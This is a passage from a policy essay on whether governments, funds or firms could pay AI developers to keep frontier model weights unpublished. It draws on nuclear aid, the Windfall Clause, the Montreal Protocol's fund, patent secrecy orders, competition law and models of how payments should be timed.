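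Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and others debated the finding with Fuhrmann in the same journal in 2010. Most countries that received civilian help never sought a bomb, and a government that already wanted one had good reason to ask for reactors and training. The agreements may therefore have partly reflected an interest in weapons rather than caused it. Kroenig's research found that the risk came from sensitive help, such as enrichment plants, bomb designs and weapons-grade material.

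Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied technical aid from the IAEA, which is closer to what the NPT promises. They found that countries that received aid related to making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons. Nicholas Miller (2017), however, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He argues that these programmes attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, which offsets the technical help they provide towards building a bomb.

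Kroenig's distinction suggests that a pool should share finished models before it shares the means to train them. Belfield similarly compares training a model to enriching uranium and says the pool could supply the product. But a finished model is easier to misuse than reactor fuel, since one trained to repair software may already be good at attacking it. The risk that sharing helps recipients build dangerous capabilities is therefore probably greater for AI than for nuclear technology.

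Miller's point about dependence is more encouraging. A country that ran its tax office and hospitals on the pool's models would have a strong reason to keep its promise. Scrutiny would help less. Inspectors might catch a secret weapons programme years before it produced a bomb, but a developer with finished weights can publish them in an afternoon.

### Cooperation without computing power

Members could also share safety tests, defensive software and warnings about newly discovered flaws. Ho and colleagues suggest using the Collaborative's models to repair critical infrastructure and give experts a head start in studying new threats. A government worried about cyberattacks might value this help highly.

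A threat to stop sharing warnings about software flaws would not be very believable, because the other members would be reluctant to carry it out. If a French developer published a dangerous model, French hospitals would need the warnings even more than before, and an attack on the hospitals could spread to neighbouring countries.

Joint research would be easier to withhold. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, where researchers from many countries would get computing power and access to leading developers' models. Visitors might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce a model. But they could run many safety tests through an API, and research on how models work internally doesn't always need the newest ones. A developer could give a foreign laboratory the weights of models no better than existing open ones, and hosted access to its latest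 models.

Shared computing facilities and technical cooperation would replace some of the scientific contact and prestige that researchers at a firm like Z.ai get from publishing. They wouldn't replace customers, so they would probably work better alongside a payment than as the whole offer.

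## Could AI profits or a global fund pay for restraint?

If shared computing works best alongside a payment, governments could fund that payment from their own budgets, but several proposals would raise money from AI companies or through an international fund. These proposals were mostly meant to spread the gains from AI to poorer countries, and few were written with open release in mind.

### The Windfall Clause

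*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known proposal. A firm that signed the clause would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The share would rise in brackets, as with income tax. The thresholds are set as fractions of world output, so ordinary growth and inflation wouldn't push a firm into a higher bracket. The table converts them into dollars using world output of about $117 trillion in 2025.

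| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of this slice the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $117bn | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $117bn to $1.17tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.17tn to $11.7tn | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $11.7tn | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes $2.34 trillion in profit, or 2% of world output. It would owe nothing on the first $117 billion, 1% of the next $1,053 billion ($10.5 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1,170 billion ($234 billion), for a total of about $245 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues use "windfall" for profits of at least 1% of world output. The small payments below that level are meant to test the arrangement and make it harder for a firm to deny later that it intended to be bound.

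A firm might sign to attract staff, please customers or make governments less likely to seize its profits. The promise's expected cost is also low while a windfall remains unlikely. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a firm with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, and put the expected cost of its promise at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the low expected cost also makes the promise lawful for American company directors, who must act in the company's interests.

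A promise that costs the giver little is also worth little to a holdout. On the same assumptions, everything the firm might ever donate would be worth $650 million today, shared across the whole world. A 1% chance may be too low after the progress of the past few years, but even so, the money would arrive long after Moonshot or Z.ai had decided whether to publish its current model. A fund could borrow against the promise, but lenders would discount it for the same risk and delay.

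A windfall clause might also help by making competition less intense. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models firms racing to build very powerful AI and finds that they would gain from signing in a wide range of cases, more often when the race is more dangerous. But the model is about firms that rush out unsafe systems, and a firm can publish its weights without racing for enormous profits.

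### How far are AI firms from paying?

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under these brackets, and Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since passed the first threshold, with about $159 billion in pre-tax profit in 2025, or 0.14% of world output. If it had signed the clause, it would have owed 1% of the $42 billion above that threshold, or $420 million. Its profit would have to be more than seven times as large to count as a windfall, and most of it now comes from advertising.

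Firms that mainly sell AI models are much further from owing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in 2025, and Z.ai is still losing money. Even if all of Z.ai's hosted revenue were profit, that revenue would have to grow more than seventyfold before the firm owed any money.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, in which it capped its investors' returns and promised any returns above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the industry whose structure required it to hand over profits above a set level. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

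### Shares in AI companies

In exchange, OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. It said it would spend $25 billion on health research and on protecting society against the dangers of AI. This money could be available much sooner than a windfall, and one could argue that paying a developer to withhold a dangerous model is a way of protecting society against those dangers.

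However, the foundation would have a conflict of interest. If it paid Moonshot to withdraw a free rival to ChatGPT, its shares would probably rise in value. Drug companies have made similar payments to delay cheap generic medicines, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that these can break competition law. The foundation could reduce the problem by giving money to an independent body that chose which releases to stop, but Chinese officials might still see the offer as coming from a competitor.

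A public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Dennis and colleagues describe this as an "AI Growth Bond" and credit the idea to Casey, Roy and Rockall (2024). In their international version, the dividends would go to many countries. The fund would grow with the industry, so it would have the most money to distribute when AI was causing the most disruption.

Shares could also give a holdout a financial reason to discourage releases. Suppose the Chinese government held $50 billion of shares in American developers that keep their models closed, and the release of a strong Chinese model cut the shares' value by 1%. The government would lose $500 million. But it could sell the shares before the release unless the agreement prevented this. Congress would also be very unlikely to give China a large stake in America's leading AI companies. The idea is more realistic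 for a country like the UAE, whose funds already want to invest in OpenAI.

### The UN's proposed fund

In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, contributions would be voluntary, and the aim is for every country to reach what Guterres's 2025 report on financing called a "minimum irreducible AI capacity".

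Progress on a global AI fund has been slow. When Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* covered his plans, Guterres was still promising to present recommendations "soon". In late November a summit in Barbados urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more, and participants suggested regional pools of chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no new money, however.

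Donors have pledged smaller sums to other AI programs. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI for development in Africa. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, began with $400 million. It supports open AI, so its backers are unlikely to pay anyone to keep a model closed.

The United States is also unlikely to support a UN fund with power over AI developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Dennis and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt: only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

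### How much restraint could the money buy?

The next table uses three of the earlier estimates of Z.ai's six-month reservation price, starting with the original middle estimate of $126 million. It assumes that Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all ask for the same amount, and that a fund renews the deals every six months.

| Price per firm for six months | Yearly cost for four firms | How long $3bn would last | How long $25bn would last |
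|---|---|---|---|
| $126m | $1.0bn | 3 years | 25 years |
| $460m | $3.7bn | 10 months | 7 years |
| $2.1bn | $16.8bn | 2 months | 18 months |

The UN's target would therefore be useful only if prices were near the bottom of the range. That range leaves out any payment the Chinese government might want, which could be more than all four firms ask for. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion would cover much more, but the foundation would have to give up most of its medical research to spend it this way.

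The UN's money is also meant for different countries. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which finds that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for example through applications designed for health and farming. The fund's intended recipients therefore have no dangerous weights to withhold, and the likely holdouts don't need basic help. It would be hard to justify using a fund set up to train teachers and buy chips for poor countries to send $126 million to a company worth tens of billions.

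### The case for attaching conditions

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American policy, argues that the United States should use AI's gains for bargaining as well as charity. For example, the United States could give allies monitored access to its best private models if they took steps at home to stop AI weapons from spreading. The essay cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, since it helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and also served American interests by creating stronger allies and new markets.

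The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Money or access to a medical model makes a country better off without much changing its strength relative to the United States. Unmonitored access to the best models, or a vote on how developers use them, could change that relative strength a great deal. The essay argues that sharing benefits alone is unlikely to persuade China to stop developing the most advanced AI, because China would be left with little if Washington broke the agreement.

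An agreement that covered only the release of weights would require much less, so ordinary benefits might be enough. Benefits and power are hard to separate, though, because Chinese developers could spend a large payment on chips.

### The objection that aid becomes leverage

Critics think this approach would turn help for poor countries into a tool of the powerful. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare it to the rivalry over foreign aid, in which poorer countries have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Such deals might bring these countries useful technology in the short term, but would do little to help them build their own or influence the rules. Dennis and colleagues add that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

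This objection is much stronger for Kenya than for China. China can refuse a bad offer and publish more models, so paying it is closer to trade than to aid. Kenya is less able to refuse and, like Chile, has no frontier model to withhold. Making Kenya's aid depend on closed weights would not improve safety, and a donor would more likely use the condition to win diplomatic support or keep Chinese suppliers out. It makes sense to attach such conditions only to payments to states and firms that could publish a dangerous model, and to keep those payments out of the aid budget.

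*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists access for developing regions among the main benefits of open release, since people there can study frontier models and adapt them to local needs. A deal that paid China to end its open releases would take those benefits from Kenya without compensating it. The UN's fund could subsidise hosted access for countries that lost a free model, which is probably a better use of $3 billion than paying developers.

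### Joining access to non-proliferation

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in December, tries to combine the two aims. Its three parts are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Eight months earlier, Wiaterek and Snoeij, who both worked on the framework, had criticised how great powers use such schemes.

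A donor could apply "conditions of safety" to the help itself or to the recipient. It could share a crop disease diagnosis tool rather than a frontier model's weights, and ask for nothing in return. Or it could help only governments that promise to stop dangerous models from spreading, which, unlike the first approach, would make the help an inducement.

ICT4Peace (2026) proposes an explicit bargain in which states would accept binding rules on extreme risks, including the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks, and in return get help adapting open models and access to pooled computing power in their region. The rules would cover only systems above a threshold of computing power and ability. ICT4Peace argues that binding rules won't attract broad support without these benefits. It also treats open foundation models as public goods, so developers could presumably keep publishing anything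 below the threshold. That would answer much of the complaint from countries like Kenya, as long as the threshold rose when models of a given strength stopped being dangerous.

### The fund that brought in India and China

Governments have paid holdouts through a global fund before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out. They used little of these chemicals at the time, but both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators, and their growing use could have undone much of the reduction made by other countries.

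China and India both wanted money and access to the technology for making substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. China called for an international fund in 1989. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, argued that rich countries had damaged the ozone layer and should pay for the remedy. India also wanted its obligations to depend on whether the help arrived.

In June 1990, governments meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and agreed to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined. They also amended the Protocol to acknowledge that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, though the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members had also given them a reason to join.

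The fund has since spent roughly $5 billion. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production over about a decade. China's payment was slightly more than the middle estimate for keeping one Z.ai model closed for six months.

Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and contested decisions need a majority of each group. This partly answers Wiaterek and Snoeij by showing that donors can attach conditions to money without controlling it alone. A fund for AI could give China and the countries that rely on open models the same kind of say over which releases were dangerous enough to pay to prevent.

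Deciding how much to pay would be harder. The Multilateral Fund covers the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, which engineers can check by inspecting a factory. Z.ai would mostly lose future business by withholding its weights, so it could easily exaggerate the amount. China also had good substitutes for CFCs, but hosted access is a poor substitute for weights if a hospital can't send its data abroad. A single release could undo a deal over weights, whereas the Protocol could tolerate some cheating and delay because every tonne of CFCs a country gave up helped the ozone layer.

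## What can a government offer its own AI firms?

A government can offer a firm in its own country more than a foreign payer can. It can buy the firm's products, cut its taxes, speed up its permits and shield it from lawsuits. If the firm refuses, the government may be able to pass a law instead. So far, however, governments have more often given AI developers special treatment for publishing weights than for withholding them.

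### Benefits that could depend on closed weights

| Benefit | Possible condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Ministries buy only from firms that keep their most dangerous weights unpublished | Many likely suppliers already do |
| Tax credits | The firm repays the credit if it publishes within a set period | They are worth little to a firm without taxable profits, unless the government pays in cash |
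| Cheap compute and power | The subsidy stops if the firm publishes | The firm may use them to train a stronger model |
| Protection from liability | Damages are capped for misuse of hosted models only | Victims may go uncompensated |
| Faster licensing | Models that will only be hosted get a quicker review | Officials have less time to find dangers |
| Purchase | The government buys the exclusive right to publish the weights | The firm still holds a copy that thieves could take |

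A contract is worth to a firm only the profit it brings. If a defence ministry spends $300 million a year on hosted access and the supplier keeps 30% as profit, cancellation would cost the supplier $90 million a year. Making the contract conditional on the supplier not releasing its weights could cost the ministry very little, since it needs the service anyway.

Faster licensing might be the best bargain. If a new model would earn its developer $4 million a day in gross profit, approval 30 days earlier would be worth $120 million, about as much as the middle estimate for keeping one Z.ai model closed for six months. There is also a reasonable case for reviewing hosted models more quickly, because a developer can withdraw one if officials miss a problem.

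Liability protection is harder to defend. If a firm sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion in damages, full protection is worth about $100 million a year to it. But that protection would also give the firm less reason to watch for misuse, which is the main safety advantage of hosting a model.

A government could buy the right to publish a model and leave it unused, while the developer went on selling hosted access. In 1839 France bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, in exchange for lifetime pensions, but it gave the process to the public. A government could also withhold a model while it was dangerous and publish it after newer open models had overtaken it, so that hospitals and universities would still get it eventually.

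### Rules that favour publication

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they publish the weights under a free licence and publicly describe the model's design and use, though they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that developers charge for or models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. It therefore doesn't reward publishing a frontier model, but it makes publication more attractive to smaller developers that might one day train one.

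China's support is broader and less formal. Its leaders have promoted open source for years, cities issue vouchers that cover part of a developer's computing costs, and the draft export rules offer automatic licences for publishing weights. A 2024 draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars would have relieved developers of free open-source AI of some liability if they explained the risks. Beijing could reverse much of this by limiting the vouchers to firms that keep their strongest weights closed.

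In the United States, leading AI laboratories want Congress to protect them from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. These threats include theft of their models and distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes granting this "safe harbour" only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable models on a regular schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. The regular schedule is meant to give developers a predictable American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek.

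If the evaluators were strict, a laboratory could publish its older models under the proposal and still withhold its newest. Congress could also offer the same legal protection in return for keeping dangerous weights closed, but using the protection for both purposes would be difficult if evaluators and laboratories disagreed about which models were dangerous.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies signed, asks for more compute for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. A subsidy that required closed weights would meet only part of that request.

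### A model of how developers respond

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how exemptions for open models change developers' choices. In the paper's model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a use such as law or medicine. A regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open), and a penalty, p, for any AI model below it. The penalty represents the regulatory costs that open models avoid. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to share revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the AI model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

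Openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve but forces it to pay more of the running costs. The developer loses licence revenue and has to document the model and manage its risks, but gains reputation and saves on hosting. It will meet the threshold instead of staying closed if the penalty is at least

p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the model's original performance, which sets the cost of releasing it. α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work, which sets the revenue. If the model is closed, the developer gets a share δ of that revenue. The reputation gain is ε and the hosting cost is c, both per unit of performance.

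Suppose full openness would cost a developer $50 million in licence revenue and $90 million in release costs, but bring $10 million in reputation and save $5 million in hosting, for a net loss of $125 million. Meeting a threshold halfway along the scale would cost half that, so the penalty must reach $62.5 million. For a stronger model with all these figures ten times as high, the penalty must reach $625 million.

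The model predicts three kinds of result:

- If a model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both firms, because the specialist improves it enough to increase the revenue they share.
- If a model is strong, a rule that works takes income from the developer and gives it to the specialist.
- If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer stays closed and pays it, and nobody gains any openness. Very strict rules with high penalties can make it withdraw the model altogether.

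A government that wants closed weights can replace the penalty with a payment for staying below the threshold. The developer in the example would need no payment, because it would already lose by releasing its weights. This describes OpenAI well but not Moonshot, which publishes a very strong model. The mismatch is probably because Qiu and colleagues model only one developer, which has no rival to win customers from by publishing. They suggest adding competition in future work. They also assume that openness is generally beneficial and acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety.

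A related model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) does include a rival. Over two periods, an established developer chooses its licence fee and how open to be, and can use both to keep its customer from switching to the rival. If the law requires full openness, the developer earns what it can in the first period and loses the customer in the second. An established firm therefore has a commercial reason to oppose such a law, whatever it believes about safety.

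### Paying inventors to keep quiet

The United States first ordered inventors to keep their work secret during the First World War. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended such orders into peacetime and gives inventors a right to compensation. The Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then can't publish the idea, discuss it with anyone who didn't already know of it, or seek a foreign patent without permission. The screening list has included batteries and efficient solar generators as well as weapons (Maune 2012, *Patent Secrecy Orders*).

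A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Anyone who violates it can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the inventor can lose both the patent and any claim to compensation. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that only five applicants a year will ask the office to lift an order.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from 5,915 in 2020. Agencies imposed 356 new ones in 2024, almost three times as many as the year before. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), puts the latest total at 6,543. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received about 15 a year on average from 2020 to 2024, and 18 in 2025.

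Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, an inventor can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order. If the two can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just, and the inventor must sue for the rest. A developer whose loss the agency put at $126 million would then get at most $94.5 million without going to court.

Payments seem to be rare. A 1980 report to the U.S. Congress found that neither the Patent Office nor the military's patent board kept track of them, and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". In *Linick v. USA* (2012), an engineer sought $2.5 million from the Army for contracts he said he had lost because of a secrecy order. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled against him because he couldn't prove that his idea was valuable. According to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations Your Genius Patent Is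 Now a Military Secret*, private claimants usually have this problem because there is no market for an invention that must be kept secret.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic designed a way to confuse heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from an aircraft, and received a secrecy order in 2009. They sought compensation from the Air Force for five years, then sued. The government lifted the order and eventually settled for $63,000, which Financial Advisor describes as a rare payment to private inventors in the law's 65 years.

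The Act wouldn't stop an AI developer from publishing weights, because it applies only to patent applications and nobody needs a patent to publish a model. A new law could copy it, but should set compensation differently. A developer that sold hosted access to its model would have better evidence of its worth than Linick had. But the recruits and fame the developer lost by withholding the weights would be just as hard to prove. A formula fixed in advance, such as a share of the model's training cost, would be cruder but much more believable.

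Poor compensation also encourages people to avoid the system. Maune warns that inventors who expect to be underpaid may keep their ideas as trade secrets instead of seeking patents. Those ideas at least stay unpublished, but an AI developer that expected an order could avoid it by publishing the weights before officials had looked at them.

### Free speech

American courts presume that an order forbidding speech in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, argues that it should be at least as hard to silence a private inventor, whose information never came from the government, as it was to silence the newspapers. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order.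 Courts have rarely ruled on the point, partly because of cases like the Damnjanovics', in which the court held that they could no longer challenge their order on free-speech grounds once the government had lifted it.

Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to machines. Another essay in Lawfare replies that language models are models of human expression and have a strong claim to full protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the matter unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. In earlier film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and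 prompt access to a judge, and it made the censor prove the case for a ban.

A voluntary deal has a stronger legal basis than a mandatory restriction. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review, but published a book about Vietnam without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the agreement and gave the government his profits from the book. A developer that accepts money to keep a model closed would also have agreed to the restriction, although it isn't a government employee with access to official secrets.

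However, there are limits on the conditions the government can attach to its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide how the groups spent its money but couldn't use the grant to control what they said outside the programme. If weights count as speech, a restriction on models trained with subsidised chips would be legally safer than one on every model the firm makes.

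### Subsidy and trade rules

In the EU, a government generally needs the European Commission's approval before giving one firm an advantage that could distort competition. Grants of up to €300,000 over three years are exempt. If France wanted to pay Mistral $100 million to withhold a model, it would have to show that the payment served a common interest and was no larger than necessary. Rivals could object that they were keeping their own models closed without being paid.

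World Trade Organization rules are less of an obstacle. They prohibit subsidies that depend on exports or on using domestic goods, but the main subsidy agreement covers trade in goods, and hosted access is probably a service. A tax credit for keeping weights closed might therefore be lawful, but if it also required firms to use domestic chips, a chip-exporting country could bring a complaint.

### Could a closed laboratory pay a rival?

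OpenAI or Anthropic might have more to gain from keeping a rival's model closed than any government department, but competition law makes it risky for them to pay for this themselves. The leading case, *FTC v. Actavis*, concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Actavis had developed a cheaper generic version and argued that Solvay's patent was invalid or didn't cover it. In a 2006 settlement, Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years.

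The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, arguing that the promotional work was a cover for paying a competitor to stay off the market. A lower court dismissed the case because the patent might have kept Actavis out even longer. In 2013 the Supreme Court revived the case by five votes to three. It declined to presume that all such deals are illegal and told judges to weigh their effects. A large payment is suspicious if it far exceeds the cost of the lawsuit it settles and isn't a fair price for some other service.

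A closed laboratory would have a weaker defence than Solvay because it has no patent that might lawfully stop Moonshot from publishing. *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), in which one bar exam course provider paid another to leave the Georgia market, may be a closer comparison. The Supreme Court held that courts need not study the effects of such an agreement to find it illegal. A court might be more lenient about a promise not to publish, because Moonshot would still compete by selling hosted access. But the promise would remove the version of the model that does most to push down prices.

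The laboratory would presumably argue that it was protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when an engineers' association said that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that competition law doesn't let firms decide for themselves that competition is harmful. A private payment to a rival not to publish would therefore probably be unlawful in the United States, and European law is no more permissive.

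A government could make the payments itself, choose which releases to stop, and fund the deals with a tax on every large AI company. Congress could also approve specific agreements in advance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to protect companies from competition claims while they coordinated medical supplies under its supervision. The laboratories have asked for a safe harbour, and Congress could respond by writing similar rules for AI, with officials rather than competitors deciding which weights are too dangerous to release.

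### Paying or forbidding

A subsidy and a ban impose the same loss on people who would have used the open model. They differ mainly in whether the government or the developer bears the developer's loss. Suppose a country has five frontier developers. Three would stay closed for a year anyway, and the other two would need $100 million and $400 million to do the same. If the government can't tell them apart and has to offer all five the same amount, it must pay $400 million each, or $2 billion in total. The two developers' losses come to $500 million, so the industry receives $1.5 billion more than it loses.

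Taxes also discourage some work and investment. By one common rule of thumb, raising a dollar in tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, which would add $500 million here. Under a ban, the two developers would lose the same $500 million and the government would pay only for inspectors and lawyers. Negotiating with each firm separately would make the subsidy cheaper, but it would reward firms that exaggerated their interest in publishing.

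A ban stops a release even if it would do more good than harm, whereas a firm can refuse a subsidy if publishing is worth more to it. Developers could also move abroad or challenge the ban in court, and if a judge suspended it for even a day, they could publish weights that could not be recalled. A firm that had accepted a subsidy would have less reason to sue.

Closed laboratories would gain most from a general subsidy because it would pay them for what they already do, though a ban would also help them by removing competing models that are free. Finance ministries would probably prefer the ban because it costs them less. Open developers would rather have neither, but would choose compensation over an unpaid ban. The choice makes little difference to chip companies and downstream users.

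Neither approach helps much if a foreign model at least as strong is already public, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was when Amazon published Ergo. The domestic tools would be more useful in China, where the strongest open developers are, or as part of an agreement in which each government dealt with its own firms. A foreign payer could then give Beijing chips or money and let it decide how to restrain Moonshot. Beijing might forbid publication and keep the payment, which would satisfy the payer unless Moonshot's researchers left for a country that still let them publish.

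## How should payments be spread over time?

If a government pays Moonshot in January to keep a model closed for a year, Moonshot can publish the weights in February and keep the money. If the government promises to pay in December instead, it can refuse to pay after Moonshot has spent a year losing customers. The first risk is worse, because a missed payment can still be made later, whereas a release is permanent. The obvious remedy is to pay for one short period at a time.

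### The price of one more quarter

Let W be what a developer would gain by publishing today, and W′ what it would gain by publishing a quarter later. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives in three months. A developer that publishes now gets W. One that waits a quarter and then publishes gets the payment, p, plus δ × W′. Waiting is worthwhile if

p ≥ W − δ × W′

Suppose W is $2 billion and δ is 0.97. If the model doesn't age, W′ is also $2 billion, and the payment must be at least $60 million. If the model loses 20% of its release value each quarter, W′ is $1.6 billion, and the first payment must be at least $448 million.

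| Quarter | Release value with ageing | Payment needed with ageing | Payment needed without ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00bn | $448m | $60m |
| 2 | $1.60bn | $358m | $60m |
| 3 | $1.28bn | $287m | $60m |
| 4 | $1.02bn | $229m | $60m |
| **Year** | | **$1.32bn** | **$240m** |

Keeping the model closed permanently costs the same either way, because both streams of payments are worth $2 billion today if they continue for ever. Ageing moves most of that cost to the first few quarters.

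The payments in the table are made at the start of each quarter, so the developer could take the first $448 million and release the weights the same day. The payer should instead pay at the end of the quarter and add 3% for the wait, which makes the first payment $462 million. The developer then bears the risk that the payer will default after three months. Shorter periods reduce the amount at risk. With weekly payments, the developer would lose only about $39 million if the payer defaulted in the first week.

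The middle estimate for keeping a Z.ai model closed for six months was $126 million. If the model ages at the same rate, that implies a release value of about $317 million, with $71 million due for the first quarter and $57 million for the second.

### Who gains from waiting

The developer's bargaining position weakens as the model ages. Each week of talks costs it about $39 million at first, and after a year its threat to publish is worth only $819 million. The payer therefore has a reason to stall, and a developer that suspects stalling has a reason to publish. But the payer also gains less from preventing release as time passes, because attackers may by then have other models that are just as good.

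If the payer persuades other developers to stop publishing better models, this model's release value will fall more slowly. If it falls by 5% a quarter, the first payment would be only $157 million, but the release value after a year would still be $1.63 billion. A payer that persuades every holdout should therefore expect to make smaller payments for much longer.

Each new model gives the developer a reason to renegotiate. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro 100 days later, so a one-year contract that covered only K3 would have been nearly useless by November. If a developer finishes two models a year and each release is worth $2 billion, it will want up to $4 billion a year to keep both closed. A contract could cover every model above an agreed level of ability, but the parties would have to price models that don't exist yet. One solution is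 to tie the payment to how far the developer's newest model outperforms the best published weights on agreed tests.

A fixed end date causes a different problem. Finke warns that AI developers who expect a limit on training to expire will use the time before then to prepare. A developer under a release deal could similarly save up its models and publish them all on the day the deal ended. For agreements that limit AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, which is less than most of the 86 treaties in one earlier study required. Four months' notice would also give defenders time to prepare for a release, and the payer could enforce it by holding back the last payments until the notice period ended.

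### Why a willing buyer may not pay

All this assumes the payer wants to start paying. In Harstad's conservation model, the buyer may hold off even when a deal would benefit both sides, and the model can be used to estimate how often the forest is lost as a result. In each period, the buyer decides whether to buy a forest at price P. If it doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut down the trees. Cutting them down earns the owner C and costs the buyer E.

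The owner waits only if it expects a sale, and the buyer pays only if it fears cutting, so each side acts with some probability. Leaving out the buyer's cost of guarding the forest, these are

chance of buying = C ÷ (P − C) × (1 − δ) ÷ δ

chance of cutting = (1 − δ) × P ÷ (E − δ × P)

In this model, if releasing the weights is worth $2 billion to the developer and causes $10 billion of harm, and the price of withholding them is $4 billion, the payer has a 3.1% chance of buying each quarter. If it doesn't buy, the developer has a 2.0% chance of publishing that quarter. Over time, the chance of a deal is 62% and the chance of a release is 38%. A release becomes more likely if the developer asks for more money. At a price of $6 billion, the chance of a deal falls to 27%.

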